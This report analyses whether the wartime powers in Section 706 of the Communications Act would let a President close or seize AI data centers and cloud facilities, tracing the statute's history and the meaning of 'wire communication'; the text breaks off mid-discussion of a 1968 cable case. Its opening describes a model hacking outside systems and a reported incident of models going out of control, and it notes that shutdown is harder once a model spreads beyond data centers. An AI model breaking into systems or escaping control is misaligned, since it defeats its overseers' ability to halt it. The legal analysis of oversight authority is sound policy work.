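# Whether Section 706 of the Communications Act reaches AI data centers and cloud services

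## What Section 706 says and why AI data centers raise the question

Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 (47 U.S.C. § 606) gives the President emergency powers over radio and wire communication. Congress wrote it in the age of telegraph lines, telephone exchanges and radio stations. Under subsection (d), a President who has proclaimed a state or threat of war may close or take over any "facility or station for wire communication". The Act does not define "facility", and no court has decided whether the phrase covers data centers, where companies train and run artificial intelligence models, or the cloud services that rent out the computers inside them.

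The question could arise if officials told the President that an AI model still in training had started breaking into outside computer systems, but the developer disputed this and kept the training run going. If the President wanted to stop it that night, the order would have to cite a law that authorized it.

The government has no AI statute to cite if it wants to halt an AI model. In July 2026, after OpenAI admitted that its models had gone out of control and hacked a major repository of computer code, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced an AI Kill Switch Act. According to the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI models go rogue* (2026), Lieu wanted the government to have "the clear authority and process to shut down rogue AI models", which suggests that the sponsors did not think it had one. None of the year's bills on frontier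 AI (the most capable models) had become law by December 4, 2026, when Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) counted three serious ones in *The strongest AI bills yet*, the SAFE AI Act, the MONITOR Act and the FRONTIER Act. The SAFE draft would supply the missing power by letting the Secretary of Commerce issue emergency halting orders almost as soon as it passed.

The closest thing to a precedent is an order issued under export law. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend all access by foreign nationals to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so within hours it switched both models off for everyone (Rozenshtein, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, 2026). No judge ruled on the order. Anthropic cooperated instead of suing, and Commerce lifted the controls on June 30 (HSF Kramer, *License to model*, 2026). An order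 on plausible but untested authority can therefore work for two and a half weeks, which may be all a President needs. But export controls act on foreigners' access to a technology, and it is hard to say what has been exported if American staff train a model in the United States and show it to nobody else.

The White House's AI policy does not fill the gap either. An executive order of June 2, 2026 created a framework for frontier models that Greenberg Traurig's *White House Issues Executive Order Targeting Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes as voluntary. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a survey of who may order a halt under forty AI laws and agreements, notes that the framework expressly disclaims any licensing requirement. The survey lists no halting provision for the accord that the White House and the AI industry announced on September 29. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’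 executive order and industry accord*, reported the accord as a choice to work with companies instead of regulating them. By October, Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, called the result a de facto licensing system under a framework the administration had not published. Such informal pressure can delay a release, but it provides no legal basis for an order that a developer resists.

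Shutting down an AI system is harder legally than technically. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) rates a shutdown as relatively straightforward while the system stays inside data centers, and much harder once it has spread to personal computers. A shutdown order needs a legal basis, and Section 706 is one of the few federal statutes that already contain words like "closing" and "removal".

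### The text, subsection by subsection

Section 706 appears in Title 47 of the U.S. Code under the heading "War powers of President" and has eight subsections. Congress enacted it as section 606 of the 1934 Act and renumbered it 706 in 1984, but the Code still lists it as § 606.

A second Section 706, in the Telecommunications Act of 1996 (47 U.S.C. § 1302), causes more confusion. It concerns the spread of broadband, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which administers the Communications Act, relied on it during the long fight over net neutrality. As a result, it often comes up in writing about "Section 706" and the internet. It grants no war powers and no power to close anything.

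Subsection (a) of the 1934 provision lets the President direct carriers (companies that sell transmission to the public, such as telephone companies) to put essential defense messages ahead of other traffic while the United States is at war. A carrier that obeys is immune from liability for favoring those messages. An AI developer is not ordinarily a carrier, and even if it were, a priority rule would not stop a training run.

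Subsection (b) protects communication rather than authorizing a shutdown. It makes it a crime in wartime to obstruct interstate or foreign communication by force or threats of force, and it allows the President to use the armed forces to prevent such obstruction.

Subsection (c) deals with radio and has the widest trigger in the section. It applies when the President proclaims a war or threat of war, a public peril, a disaster or any "other national emergency", or when the country needs to stay neutral. The President may then suspend or amend FCC rules for equipment that emits electromagnetic radiation. The President may also close radio stations or hand them to a government department, and may do the same with any device that emits within a stated band of frequencies and could serve as a navigational aid beyond five miles. Congress added the language on navigational aids in 1951, when it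 worried that an enemy could use such equipment to find its way.

Subsection (d) matters most for data centers. Congress added it in January 1942, seven weeks after Pearl Harbor. To use it, the President must first proclaim "a state or threat of war involving the United States" and must deem the action necessary in the interest of national security and defense. Clause (1) then lets the President suspend or amend FCC rules for wire facilities. Clause (2) lets the President "cause the closing" of any facility or station for wire communication and order "the removal therefrom of its apparatus and equipment". Clause (3) lets the President give a federal department "use or control" of such a facility or station, with just compensation to the owners. All three powers lapse no later than six months after the state or threat of war ends. Congress may set an earlier date by concurrent resolution,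 which both houses must pass but which does not go to the President for signature.

The first of those powers, suspending or amending rules, is weak. Suspending a rule relieves a company of a duty but doesn't stop it from doing anything. Amending one might do more, but subsection (g) bars the President from making any amendment that the FCC could not lawfully make itself, and the FCC's authority over AI is doubtful. On the related question of whether the agency can override state AI laws, *Can the FCC Preempt State AI Laws* concludes that it is "highly unlikely" to succeed under the Communications Act. A President who wanted to stop a training run would therefore have to rely on the powers of closing, removal and takeover.

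The remaining subsections cover compensation, state law and penalties. Under (e), the President sets the compensation for government use or control. An owner who considers the amount too low receives 75 percent of it and may sue for the rest. This process applies to takeovers, and neither (d) nor (e) mentions payment for closing a facility. Subsection (f) leaves most state tax and police laws in place. Under (h), a person who willfully disobeys an order faces up to a year in prison, a fine of up to $1,000, or both, and a company faces a fine of up to $5,000. Congress set those fines in 1951, and the general federal fines statute now permits larger ones for most crimes. A person who disobeys with intent to injure the United States or help a foreign nation faces up to 20 years in prison.

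An executive order noted beneath the section in the U.S. Code delegates the President's powers in (a) and in (c) through (e) to the Director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, so the order need not come from the President. The delegation takes effect only once the President has issued the necessary proclamations and findings.

| Subsection | What triggers it | What it covers | What it allows |
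|---|---|---|---|
| (a) | A war in which the United States is engaged | Messages sent over carriers subject to the Act | Putting essential defense messages first |
| (c) | A proclaimed war, threat of war, public peril, disaster or other national emergency; or the need to preserve neutrality | Radio stations, and emitting devices suitable as navigational aids beyond five miles | Changing FCC rules; closing; removing equipment; government use with compensation |
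| (d) | A proclaimed state or threat of war involving the United States | Any facility or station for wire communication | Changing FCC rules; closing; removing equipment; government use with compensation |

Subsections (c) and (d) grant nearly the same power, but a flood or an epidemic could be enough to invoke (c), while (d) requires war or the threat of war.

FEMA, the federal disaster agency, mixes up these subsections in its training page *Section 706 of 47 U.S.C. 606, Priority Communications*. The page lists the trigger for (c), public peril or disaster, under the heading of (a), and its title garbles the numbering. It presents the section mainly as a basis for emergency alerts on radio, television and cell phones. JURIST's *No Congressional Approval Needed* (2025), a commentary on presidential power over communications networks, criticizes the triggers themselves as vague because the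 Act defines neither "war" nor "national emergency".

### Data centers, and what travels over their wires

A data center is a building or campus of networked computers. In *Dr. Lee Testimony*, Lee (2026) told a House committee that data centers hold servers and networking equipment that store, process and analyze information. The testimony sorts them into enterprise, hyperscale, colocation and edge facilities. An enterprise center serves the company that built it, while hyperscale centers are the giant campuses of the largest technology firms. The owner of a colocation center leases space to tenants, who often bring their own machines. Edge centers are small sites close to users. The data centers relevant to this report are mostly large ones filled with AI chips, which are processors that do huge numbers of simple calculations at once.

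Training is the long computation that produces an AI model, which consists largely of billions of numbers called weights. The chips process batches of data, compare the model's output with a target or a score, and adjust the weights to improve the results, repeating this for weeks or months. A big model does not fit on one chip, so engineers spread the work across thousands. The chips must continually exchange partial results over copper cable and glass fiber running between racks and sometimes between buildings. These exchanges make up most of a training run's signaling by volume. Traffic with the outside world is lighter. Training data comes in, engineers send commands and monitor progress, and copies of the weights may go out to storage elsewhere.

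Inference, which means running the finished model to answer requests, depends on an outside connection. A user's question arrives over a network, the chips compute a reply, and the reply goes back the same way. When a company offers a model through an API, an interface that lets customers' software send it requests, the model's weights stay on the company's servers, as Rozenshtein notes.

A cloud service rents out computing, storage or software over a network. In one common form, infrastructure as a service, the customer gets computing power, storage and networking on demand and decides what to run on them. An AI developer may train its model this way, on rented chips in a building that someone else owns. Amazon, for instance, supplies computing to Anthropic and is also a large investor in it. An order to close the facility would then apply to the cloud provider, and it would also interrupt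 the work of any other customer using the same building.

All of these depend on lines to the outside. Ramzanali (2026) told the Senate in *Written Testimony of Asad Ramzanali* that AI data centers need fiber networks to move data in and out. One option is to leave the data center alone and close the telephone company's fiber line at its gate, which looks much more like what Congress had in mind in 1942. That would work well for stopping inference, since users could no longer reach the model. It would also cut off an AI system that was attacking outside computers over that line. But a training run could in principle continue without the line if the data is already on site and the chips are in one place. A President who wants to stop the run itself needs the statute to reach the building and the machines in it.

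Whether Section 706 reaches an AI data center depends on how the law views the data center's purpose. Signals pass over wires at nearly every stage there, and the Act defines wire communication to include facilities and services incidental to transmission as well as the transmission itself. But the data center exists to compute, and the cables between its racks support that work.

### Who has raised the question

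Very little writing connects Section 706 with AI. The fullest treatment is a short passage in the Institute for Law & AI's memo *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* (2024). It covers only subsection (c) and considers its use for AI oversight unlikely. *Kicking the Tires* (Ball and Frazier, 2026) dismisses the Communications Act in two sentences as a basis for mandatory pre-release testing of models. Both works consider standing programs of licensing or review. A single wartime order to switch something off is much closer to the section's wording than such programs are.

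Lawyers who know Section 706 well have mostly approached it as a free speech issue. Matthew Conaty, a former FCC official, warned in CERL's *How terminological ambiguities in Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934* that a President could use the priority power in subsection (a) to degrade hostile online platforms or slow the data centers behind them. He discusses data centers as hosts for public debate and does not mention AI. His longer article in the *Federal Communications Law Journal*, which the Annenberg School for Communication's *Century-Old Law Could Result in Concerning Executive Control Over Mass Communications* summarizes, also concentrates on (a). In a 2025 GBH interview, *How a century old law could be used to assert presidential control*, he said he knew of nobody else calling for reform. He dated the important scholarship to 10 or 15 years earlier, when Congress was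 debating an internet "kill switch", so it predates data centers built for training large AI models.

*Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), a paper on AI governance, proposed using cloud providers as a checkpoint for dangerous AI development, but found that the US government has limited ability to use them that way domestically. The emergency statute it considered, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, covers dealings with foreign persons, and the paper expected that domestic oversight would require new authority.

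Neither the LawAI memo nor Ball and Frazier's article analyzes subsection (d) in detail, and Conaty writes about a different subject. Any answer about how (d) applies to AI computing is therefore an inference from the statute's words and from cases about much older networks.

### The three conditions

An order under subsection (d) has to meet three conditions, and failing any one of them sinks it.

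The target must be a "facility or station for wire communication", which is the hard requirement to apply to AI. Reading the phrase too narrowly would limit the power to switchboard-era equipment, while reading it too broadly would let the President shut any office with a computer network.

The President must also issue a valid proclamation. An ordinary national emergency, which Presidents had declared 71 times under the 1976 National Emergencies Act by LawAI's count, is enough for subsection (c) but not for (d), which requires the President to proclaim a state or threat of war involving the United States. An American company's model running out of control in an American building is not obviously a threat of war. If a foreign government had stolen the model and was using it to attack power grids, the President could proclaim a threat of war much more easily, but the proclamation would not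 make a data center a wire facility.

Finally, the subsection must permit the action. Permitted actions include closing a facility, removing its equipment and putting a government department in charge of it. The subsection does not expressly authorize an order to pause one computing run, leave other customers unaffected and admit government testers, although that may be what the President wants.

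## From the 1918 telegraph takeover to the internet "kill switch" debate

Subsection (d) combines two older powers. The power to close a facility had been part of radio law since 1912. Much of the procedure for takeovers came from a 1918 congressional resolution on telephone and telegraph lines. Congress combined the two in January 1942 so that the armed forces could obtain particular lines quickly. The government first publicly cited the section as an authority over computer networks in 2009.

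### Radio and wire before 1942

Under the Radio Act of 1912, the first federal law to license radio stations, every license allowed the President, in time of war, public peril or disaster, to close the station and remove its apparatus, or to let a government department use it in return for just compensation. President Woodrow Wilson used both powers on April 6, 1917, the day the United States entered the First World War, ordering the government to take over the stations the Navy needed and authorizing the closure of the rest.

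No such condition applied to telephone and telegraph companies. In July 1918 the secretaries of war and the navy and the postmaster general told a House committee that the government needed control of the wires as a war measure. Western Union's telegraph operators were threatening to strike. On July 16 Wilson approved a joint resolution that let him take over all or part of any telephone, telegraph, radio or undersea cable network and run it until the war was over.

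Six days later Wilson took over every telephone and telegraph system in the country, effective at midnight on July 31, and put Postmaster General Albert Burleson in charge. He added the marine cables of American companies on November 2, nine days before the armistice. Unless Burleson ordered otherwise, the companies' directors, managers and employees kept running them under the companies' own names, and shareholders kept receiving regular dividends. The government returned the telephone and telegraph lines at the end of July 1919, weeks after the Supreme Court upheld the takeover in *Dakota Central Telephone Co. v. South Dakota*.

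The 1918 resolution let the President supervise, possess, control and operate the wires but did not mention closing them. A government that takes over a telephone network usually wants to keep it working. Closing made more sense for radio, because a transmitter can interfere with military signals and an enemy can listen from far away. A President who wanted to stop an AI training run would rely mainly on the power to close facilities, which Congress first designed for transmitters.

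In the war powers section of the Communications Act of 1934, subsections (a) and (b) covered messages sent by wire as well as by radio, but subsection (c) let the President close or take over only radio stations. The 1918 authority had lapsed after the war. When Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in December 1941, the President could therefore close a radio station but had no statutory authority to close a telephone exchange.

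### What Congress wanted in 1942

Eleven days after the attack, the House Committee on Interstate and Foreign Commerce recommended a bill to fill this gap. Its report, *Powers of President with Respect to Wire Communications Systems* (1941), gives the clearest evidence of what the wire power was for. The committee argued that wire and radio were "inextricably linked" because a message might travel partly by each, and a user who lost one could often switch to the other. A President who controlled only radio would therefore lack effective control.

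The committee's other reason was that the Army or Navy might need some facilities immediately, and negotiating a contract with each owner would take too long. It did not doubt that the large companies would cooperate. The Defense Communications Board had asked for the legislation. The board was an emergency body of officials from the FCC, the Army, the Navy, the State Department and the Treasury.

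The committee also described the facilities it had in mind, mentioning several thousand independent telephone companies, along with telegraph and cable facilities, and specifying that "wire" included cables. It added that "thousands of miles of wire facilities" belonged to companies that were not common carriers and were in other businesses. It did not name those businesses, but railroads and pipeline operators ran private lines at the time and are likely examples.

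That last category is the most useful one for AI, since it suggests that a company does not escape subsection (d) merely by selling something other than communication. Large technology companies that own private fiber between their data centers look much like the non-carriers of 1941, and the fiber is easy to describe as a wire facility. The committee's list is less helpful for the data centers themselves, because everything on it existed to carry messages.

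Computing over a wire was barely possible then. In September 1940 the Bell Labs mathematician George Stibitz had used a teletype in New Hampshire to operate a calculator in New York and receive its answers over the same line. Nothing in the committee's report suggests that its members were thinking of such machines, but the words they chose may still be broad enough to cover them, depending on the Act's definitions.

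The committee expected the President to act against particular facilities. It wrote that no agency planned to take over "communication systems in general" and that the President needed the power "in particular instances". An order against a single data center would fit that pattern better than a shutdown of the whole internet, though the internet is much more clearly a means of communication. The committee gave no example of a wire the government might need to close rather than use.

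Congress enacted the bill on January 26, 1942. The table compares the new subsection with the laws it drew on.

| Law | When the President could act | What the power covered | Closing | Takeover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radio Act of 1912 | War, public peril or disaster | Radio stations | Yes | Yes |
| Joint resolution of 1918 | The war then under way | Telegraph, telephone, marine cable and radio systems | Not mentioned | Yes |
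| Section 606(c) as enacted in 1934 | War or threat of war, public peril, disaster, other national emergency, or to preserve neutrality | Radio stations | Yes | Yes |
| Section 606(d), added in 1942 | State or threat of war involving the United States | Facilities or stations for wire communication | Yes | Yes |

The 1918 resolution also supplied the section's process for settling compensation and its protection for state tax and police laws.

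### The wartime orders

President Franklin Roosevelt began with radio, issuing Executive Order 8964 on December 10, 1941, three days after Pearl Harbor. The order, listed in a government catalog as *Radio stations* (1941), regulated the use, control and closing of radio stations and the priority of messages. Roosevelt could not have relied on subsection (d), because Congress had not yet enacted it.

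Roosevelt (1942) followed with an order on wires, *Executive Order 9089*, on March 6, 1942. In it he quoted the new subsection (d) and gave its powers to the Defense Communications Board. He stated that the country was at war with Japan, Germany and Italy but cited no separate proclamation of a state of war. The Board could designate specific wire facilities, or whole classes of them, for "use, control, supervision, inspection or closure" by the War Department, the Navy Department or another agency. It could do so only where this was essential to national defense and the conduct of the war, and it was to avoid disrupting industry and civilian morale as far as possible. Owners and employees were to keep the lines running as usual unless the Board decided otherwise. Roosevelt copied this arrangement almost word for word from Wilson's 1918 proclamation.

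Roosevelt interpreted his new power broadly in two ways. Subsection (d) mentions closing, removal, use and control, but his order added supervision and inspection, presumably as milder forms of control. The order also applied to "portions" of facilities, though the statute refers only to a facility or station. Both readings would help a President who wanted to inspect a data center or close one hall of it. But the executive branch adopted them in wartime, and no court tested them. Roosevelt also used the Communications Act's definitions for the order's terms, so he did not try to expand what counts as wire communication.

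Roosevelt renamed the Board the Board of War Communications in *Executive Order 9183* (1942). According to the notes in *Title 47—Telecommunications § 606*, the section's entry in the U.S. Code, President Harry Truman abolished the Board and revoked both main orders on February 24, 1947. On July 25, Congress declared that, for the purposes of the section, the war and the emergencies proclaimed in 1939 and 1941 ended that day. Under the six-month limit in subsection (d), the authority Roosevelt had used expired by late January 1948, and any later use would need a new proclamation.

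It is unclear whether the Board ever closed or seized a wire facility. Roosevelt's order set up a procedure that affected a line only after the Board designated it. Neither that order nor Truman's revocation mentions a closure or seizure. The answer may be in the Board's own records, which Truman transferred to the FCC.

The evidence of closures is better for radio. The trade weekly *Broadcasting* ran the headline "50,000 Amateur Stations Shut Down" on December 15, 1941. Even that shutdown may have rested on the FCC's ordinary licensing power rather than the President's war powers.

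Frederick Joyce, a telecommunications lawyer, was therefore wrong to write in his commentary for JURIST that no President had invoked the section's war powers since 1934. Roosevelt invoked subsection (d) by name less than six weeks after Congress enacted it. During the Korean War, Truman relied on subsection (c) in *Executive Order 10312* (1951) to provide for emergency control of radio stations. That order was more limited than Roosevelt's. As published by the Truman Library, it gave the FCC no authority to take over a station, remove its equipment or interfere with the content of its programs. President Richard Nixon revoked the order in 1969.

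A narrower version of Joyce's claim is still defensible, since no President has publicly used subsection (d) against a computer network. But the mistake matters in court, because a government lawyer could tell a judge that a President put subsection (d) into effect within weeks and that it stayed in effect for years. The other side would answer that everyone involved was thinking of telephones and telegraphs.

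### Secret drafts from the Cold War onward

After the Korean War, planning for the section's use went on largely out of public view. Presidents since Dwight Eisenhower have kept "presidential emergency action documents", orders drafted in advance for a catastrophe such as a nuclear attack. A President can sign one within minutes. The government has never declassified one, and none is known to have been used.

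One of these drafts probably dealt with Section 706 by the 1980s. The Ronald Reagan Presidential Library's *PEAD 22 and PEAD 5*, a folder from the files of Richard Levine, includes a list of withheld papers, among them a three-page draft executive order labeled PEAD 22. The archivists left in the legal materials filed with the draft, which include the full text of Section 706. The link between the draft and the section is an inference from their being filed together.

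The same folder holds Executive Order 12472 of April 1984, a public document that shows how the government expected to use Section 706. The order made the National Security Council responsible for policy on the President's wartime communications powers. The Director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy would direct the use of those powers if the President instructed it. The Director has a similar role under the delegation in force today.

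In 2004, the George W. Bush administration began reviewing the emergency drafts. The Brennan Center's *New Documents Illuminate the President’s Secret, Unchecked Emergency Powers* (2022) reported on more than 500 pages from that review. The archive withheld another 6,000 pages. At least one draft was designed to implement Section 706 and seems to predate the administration, which apparently added three more on the same subject. By 2008 there were 56 emergency drafts in total.

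In the same records, a member of the National Security Council staff wrote that the statute was "very broad" and extended beyond the common carriers within the FCC's jurisdiction. This agrees with what the House Committee on Interstate and Foreign Commerce wrote about private wires in 1941. If the drafts follow that reading, a President might already have an unsigned order that is not limited to telephone companies. But the staff member's comment is a handwritten note, not a legal opinion, and a statute that reaches beyond common carriers does not necessarily reach computers.

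### How the section became a "kill switch"

The public argument about Section 706 and the internet grew out of fear of cyberattacks. After attackers disrupted government and private networks across Estonia in 2007, American officials began to ask what the President could do if the same thing happened in the United States. The Obama administration's 2009 Cyberspace Policy Review found that the government's authority to protect privately owned infrastructure was ambiguous. According to *Building Cyber Walls* (West, 2021), the review was also the first document to list the Communications Act as a source of presidential authority in cyberspace.

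In February 2010 a Washington policy group staged a simulated cyberattack in which Jamie Gorelick, a former deputy attorney general, played the attorney general. She said several times that no settled law determined what the President could order private companies to do, even if many lives were at stake. That June, Senators Joseph Lieberman, Susan Collins and Tom Carper introduced the Protecting Cyberspace as a National Asset Act to settle the matter.

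The bill applied to infrastructure whose disruption would cause a national or regional catastrophe. The Department of Homeland Security judged this by a combination of factors, including more than 2,500 prompt deaths and more than $25 billion in economic damage within a year. If an attack on such infrastructure was under way or imminent, the President could order emergency measures for 30 days. The President had to notify Congress and choose the least disruptive measures that would work, and no measure could continue past 120 days unless Congress agreed.

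Opponents called this an internet kill switch. Lieberman hurt his case when he argued in a television interview that China could disconnect parts of its internet in a war and that the United States needed the same ability. The sponsors presented the bill as a limit on powers the President might already have. Collins later called those powers "broad and ambiguous".

The Department of Homeland Security was less enthusiastic about a new law. Philip Reitinger, a senior official there, testified on June 15, 2010 that Section 706 and other laws "already address Presidential emergency authorities". He suggested that Congress adjust the old Act where necessary instead of passing an overlapping one. He named no particular action that Section 706 would allow against a network, so his quoted words do not amount to claiming a kill switch, although many later writers took the testimony as evidence that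 the government claimed one.

In its report *Protecting Cyberspace as a National Asset Act of 2010* (2010), the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs wrote that it understood Section 706 to let the President take over wire communications and, if the President chose, "shut a network down". This is the strongest official statement that the section reaches modern networks, but it is weak as legal authority. The committee cited only the statute itself, which it misnamed the Telecommunications Act of 1934, and did not explain why a computer network would qualify. It was also describing the work of a Congress from almost seventy years earlier, and courts give such later commentary little weight. Finally, the committee was supporting a bill that looked more moderate if the President's existing power was drastic.

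The next sentence of the committee's report matters more for AI. The committee thought it unclear whether the President could order a lesser action, like blocking a particular malicious signature (a pattern in data that security software uses to recognize an attack) or directing a company outside the communications sector, such as a power plant, to protect its own networks. The bill was meant to fill this gap.

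### Why that doubt matters for AI companies

An AI developer resembles a power plant more than a telephone company. It relies constantly on networks, and much of its equipment consists of computers wired together, but it does not sell transmission. If a power plant's internal network does not make the plant a communications facility, a developer can argue that the cables between its chips do not make a training cluster one.

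The government could respond by citing the 1941 committee report, which shows that Congress knew companies in other businesses owned wires and wanted the President to be able to reach those wires. Read together, the two reports suggest a distinction between the wires and the business they serve. In 1942 the President could probably have closed a power company's private telephone line, but not necessarily the power plant. By the same reasoning, subsection (d) would cover an AI company's outside fiber, but it is unclear whether it would cover the computing halls. This is an inference, since neither committee considered computing as a business.

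The committee suspected that Section 706 allowed a President only to shut down a whole network, not to block traffic matching a malicious signature while the network kept running. Halting one training run while a cloud facility's other customers keep their machines would be similarly selective. Closing the entire facility to stop one tenant would put the President on firmer ground as to the type of action, but would do much more damage to bystanders.

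The comparison with a power plant is less apt for the largest cloud providers, which run their own long-distance networks as well as data centers and so are partly in the communications business. An order to a provider might therefore reach the chips a developer rents from it, even if the President could not lawfully order the developer directly.

### Thompson and West

Legal scholars split over the broader question of whether the President can shut down the internet. Most who had written on it by 2021 concluded that the President had the power, but West thought they had reached that conclusion too hastily. Karson Thompson's note in the *Texas Law Review* is one of the fuller arguments for the majority view, written shortly after Egypt cut itself off from the internet in January 2011 to try to stop mass protests.

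In *Not Like an Egyptian*, Thompson (2011) described Section 706 as "open to interpretation as an outright Internet kill switch" and found this troubling. Thompson relied on *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, the 1952 case in which the Supreme Court stopped Truman from seizing the country's steel mills. Justice Robert Jackson wrote in that case that a President's power is greatest when Congress has authorized the action, uncertain when Congress has not spoken, and weakest when the President acts against Congress's will. Thompson placed a takeover of the internet's infrastructure under Section 706 in the strongest category because the President would be acting under a statute, which Truman was not.

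On this view, the only obstacle is the need to declare a state or threat of war, and Thompson did not expect that to restrain a President for long. Officials already spoke freely of cyberwar, and in 2011 the Pentagon announced that a cyberattack could count as an act of war.

Thompson's argument is weakest at an earlier step, where it mostly assumes that the internet's equipment consists of wire communication facilities. Congress has authorized the seizure of such facilities, so a takeover of the internet belongs in Jackson's strongest category only if that assumption is correct. Thompson points out that courts had allowed the FCC to regulate cable television under the Act's general language, but concedes that the agency's authority over the internet was still an open question. The note also mixes up the subsections, citing (c) for the "state or threat of war" that appears in (d). These gaps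 hardly matter for the fiber running into a data center, because a line that carries messages fits the statute's words directly. Thompson offers no argument that the computers at the end of the line also fit.

West, an Army lawyer then at US Cyber Command, reached the opposite conclusion. She asked whether existing law would let the President "quarantine, isolate, or shutdown computers" or parts of the internet during a massive cyberattack, and called that law "wholly inadequate" for the purpose. Her question is closer to the AI problem than Thompson's, because an official facing a dangerous model would want to isolate certain machines and leave the rest of the network alone.

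She cited the DNSChanger virus as an example of how slow this can be without a clear statute. The government took control of the malicious servers behind the virus and had infected computers cut off from the network. That took many months, and the government relied on court orders and the voluntary help of internet providers throughout.

West quickly dismissed subsection (d). She argued that most cyberattacks will not amount to a state or threat of war, and she thought the internet fits better under "electronic communications", a category from the wiretapping laws, than under wire communication. Her main argument concerns subsection (c). Drawing on the law professor David Opderbeck, she wrote that Congress dropped the word "systems" from the subsection in 1934 because it seemed to allow shutting down entire telephone and radio networks. When Congress expanded the subsection in 1951, it took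 care to exclude everyday devices. The internet is a system of everyday devices, so in her view Congress had in effect excluded it too. She added that the FCC had long kept computer processing separate from the communication services it regulates.

Her case against a general kill switch is strong, but parts of it do not apply to data centers. A data center is a single building or campus, which "facility" naturally describes, rather than a nationwide system or a household device. The 1934 and 1951 debates were also about the radio power, while subsection (d) has its own wording and a separate history from 1942. Her point about computer processing is more serious for AI because it depends on what a service does, not on its size, and the purpose of a data center is processing.

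West expected that a President in a crisis would invoke Section 706 even without clear authority, and she warned that the resulting legal fight would almost certainly weaken the response. She preferred a new statute that would create a national program for quarantining infected computers.

### Attempts to replace or repeal the section

Congress has neither replaced nor repealed Section 706. The Lieberman bill and its successors failed between 2010 and 2012. Their emergency powers drew some of the heaviest criticism, and the sponsors narrowed those powers with each revision. Later cybersecurity bills focused on sharing threat information. West observed that opponents who feared broad presidential powers had, by defeating the bills, left in place a statute that some people thought was even broader.

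In September 2020 Senators Rand Paul, Gary Peters and Ron Wyden introduced the Unplug the Internet Kill Switch Act to stop a President from using Section 706 to seize or cut off the internet. Representatives Tulsi Gabbard and Thomas Massie introduced a House version. The bill did not pass. Its sponsors clearly feared that the section reached the internet, but their fear is no better evidence of the section's meaning than the Senate committee's confidence in 2010.

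Senator Ed Markey's REIGN Act was a more modest proposal aimed at the secret drafts. The Brennan Center supported the bill as a way to give Congress some oversight of emergency orders that Presidents have never shown it, but the bill would not have changed the powers themselves. The wording of subsection (d) is still exactly what the House committee proposed on December 18, 1941.

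## What the Act means by wire communication

Congress added the wire power in January 1942 without defining a "facility or station for wire communication". It relied on the 1934 Act's definition of "wire communication", now in 47 U.S.C. § 153, which applies throughout the Act "unless the context otherwise requires". Whether subsection (d) reaches an AI data center depends mostly on that definition, especially the word "incidental".

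### The definition, phrase by phrase

In the U.S. Code's *Definitions* (1994), wire communication means "the transmission of writing, signs, signals, pictures, and sounds of all kinds" by "wire, cable, or other like connection" between the points of origin and reception. The definition also covers "all instrumentalities, facilities, apparatus, and services" "incidental to such transmission", such as the receipt, forwarding and delivery of communications.

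The definition covers almost any content. Signals "of all kinds" include the strings of numbers that AI chips exchange, and the definition does not require a human sender or reader. "Other like connection" easily covers glass fiber, which carries light instead of electric current but is still a physical line between two places.

Federal wiretapping law defines "wire communication" more narrowly. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Definition—"Wire Communication"*, an archived page from its manual for prosecutors, explains that the wiretap statute limits the term to "aural" transfers, meaning those that contain a human voice. West relied on the wiretapping laws when she argued that the internet fits better under "electronic communications". But those laws define their terms for their own purposes. A telegram contains no voice, so it would not count as a wire communication under the wiretap statute,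 yet telegrams were among the main things Congress had in mind when it passed the Communications Act in 1934.

"Points of origin and reception" is harder to apply inside a computer. In a telephone call, the two points are the two telephones. A computer's components constantly pass signals to one another, but it is less natural to say that any of them has sent a message.

Most of the dispute is about the phrase "incidental to such transmission". In ordinary use, something incidental accompanies or serves a more important thing. A telephone exchange is incidental to calls because it exists to connect them. The examples in the parenthesis, receiving, forwarding and delivering, are similarly ways of handling a message. Courts often read general words in light of the examples beside them, which would favor a narrow reading here. But Congress introduced these examples with "among other things"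 to show that the list was incomplete.

### The broad reading

The argument that the Act covers data centers relies on its definition of wire communication, which includes facilities and apparatus as well as the signals themselves. The computers in a data center send signals by cable to one another and to the outside world. On this reading, a data center is a facility for wire communication, and a President who has proclaimed a threat of war may close it.

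A developer could answer that the signals between its chips are not communication. It could also argue that its computers are not incidental to transmission, because the transmission only supports the computing. Even if some of the equipment in the building qualifies, the whole building may not.

### Whether signals between chips count

Congress can't have meant every signal on a conductor to count as wire communication. A laptop's processor sends signals to its memory over copper, so under that reading even a laptop with no internet connection would be a facility for wire communication, and so would a modern car.

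The government could reply that the definition applies only when a signal passes from one machine to another. A training cluster would then qualify, because its chips exchange results between racks and sometimes between buildings, but the laptop would not. That line is sensible, but it is not in the statute. It would also be unstable, because chipmakers already market whole racks of processors as a single very large processor.

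A developer could find support in *Bond v. United States*, a 2014 Supreme Court case about a woman who spread irritating chemicals where a rival would touch them. Prosecutors charged her under a ban on chemical weapons, and the statute's definition literally covered what she had used. The Court still refused to apply the ban, partly because nobody would ordinarily call those chemicals a chemical weapon. "Communication" also has an ordinary meaning, which at best barely covers chips adding up partial results.

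The developer could also object that the signals are not interstate. Under 47 U.S.C. § 152, the Act applies to "all interstate and foreign communication by wire or radio" and to the people engaged in it, and signals between two racks in Ohio don't leave the state. The government would answer that the same cluster receives data and commands from other states, and courts have read this kind of connection broadly. But that answer is weaker for a training run that already has its data on site and could continue without an outside connection.

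These doubts do not affect outside traffic. When a user in Texas sends a question to a model in Virginia and gets an answer, the question and the answer are both transmitted between two points, usually over fiber for most of the way. For inference, the government can therefore set aside the argument about chips and focus on whether the computers are incidental to that traffic.

### What the Supreme Court decided about cable television

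The best authority for reading the definition broadly is *United States v. Southwestern Cable Co.*, a 1968 U.S. Supreme Court decision. Cable companies, then a new kind of business, picked up television broadcasts with large antennas, amplified the signals and sent them by wire to paying subscribers. A San Diego television station complained that local cable systems were drawing away its audience by bringing in stations from Los Angeles. The FCC temporarily stopped those systems from expanding into new areas while it held hearings, but an appeals court ruled that the agency had no authority to do so.

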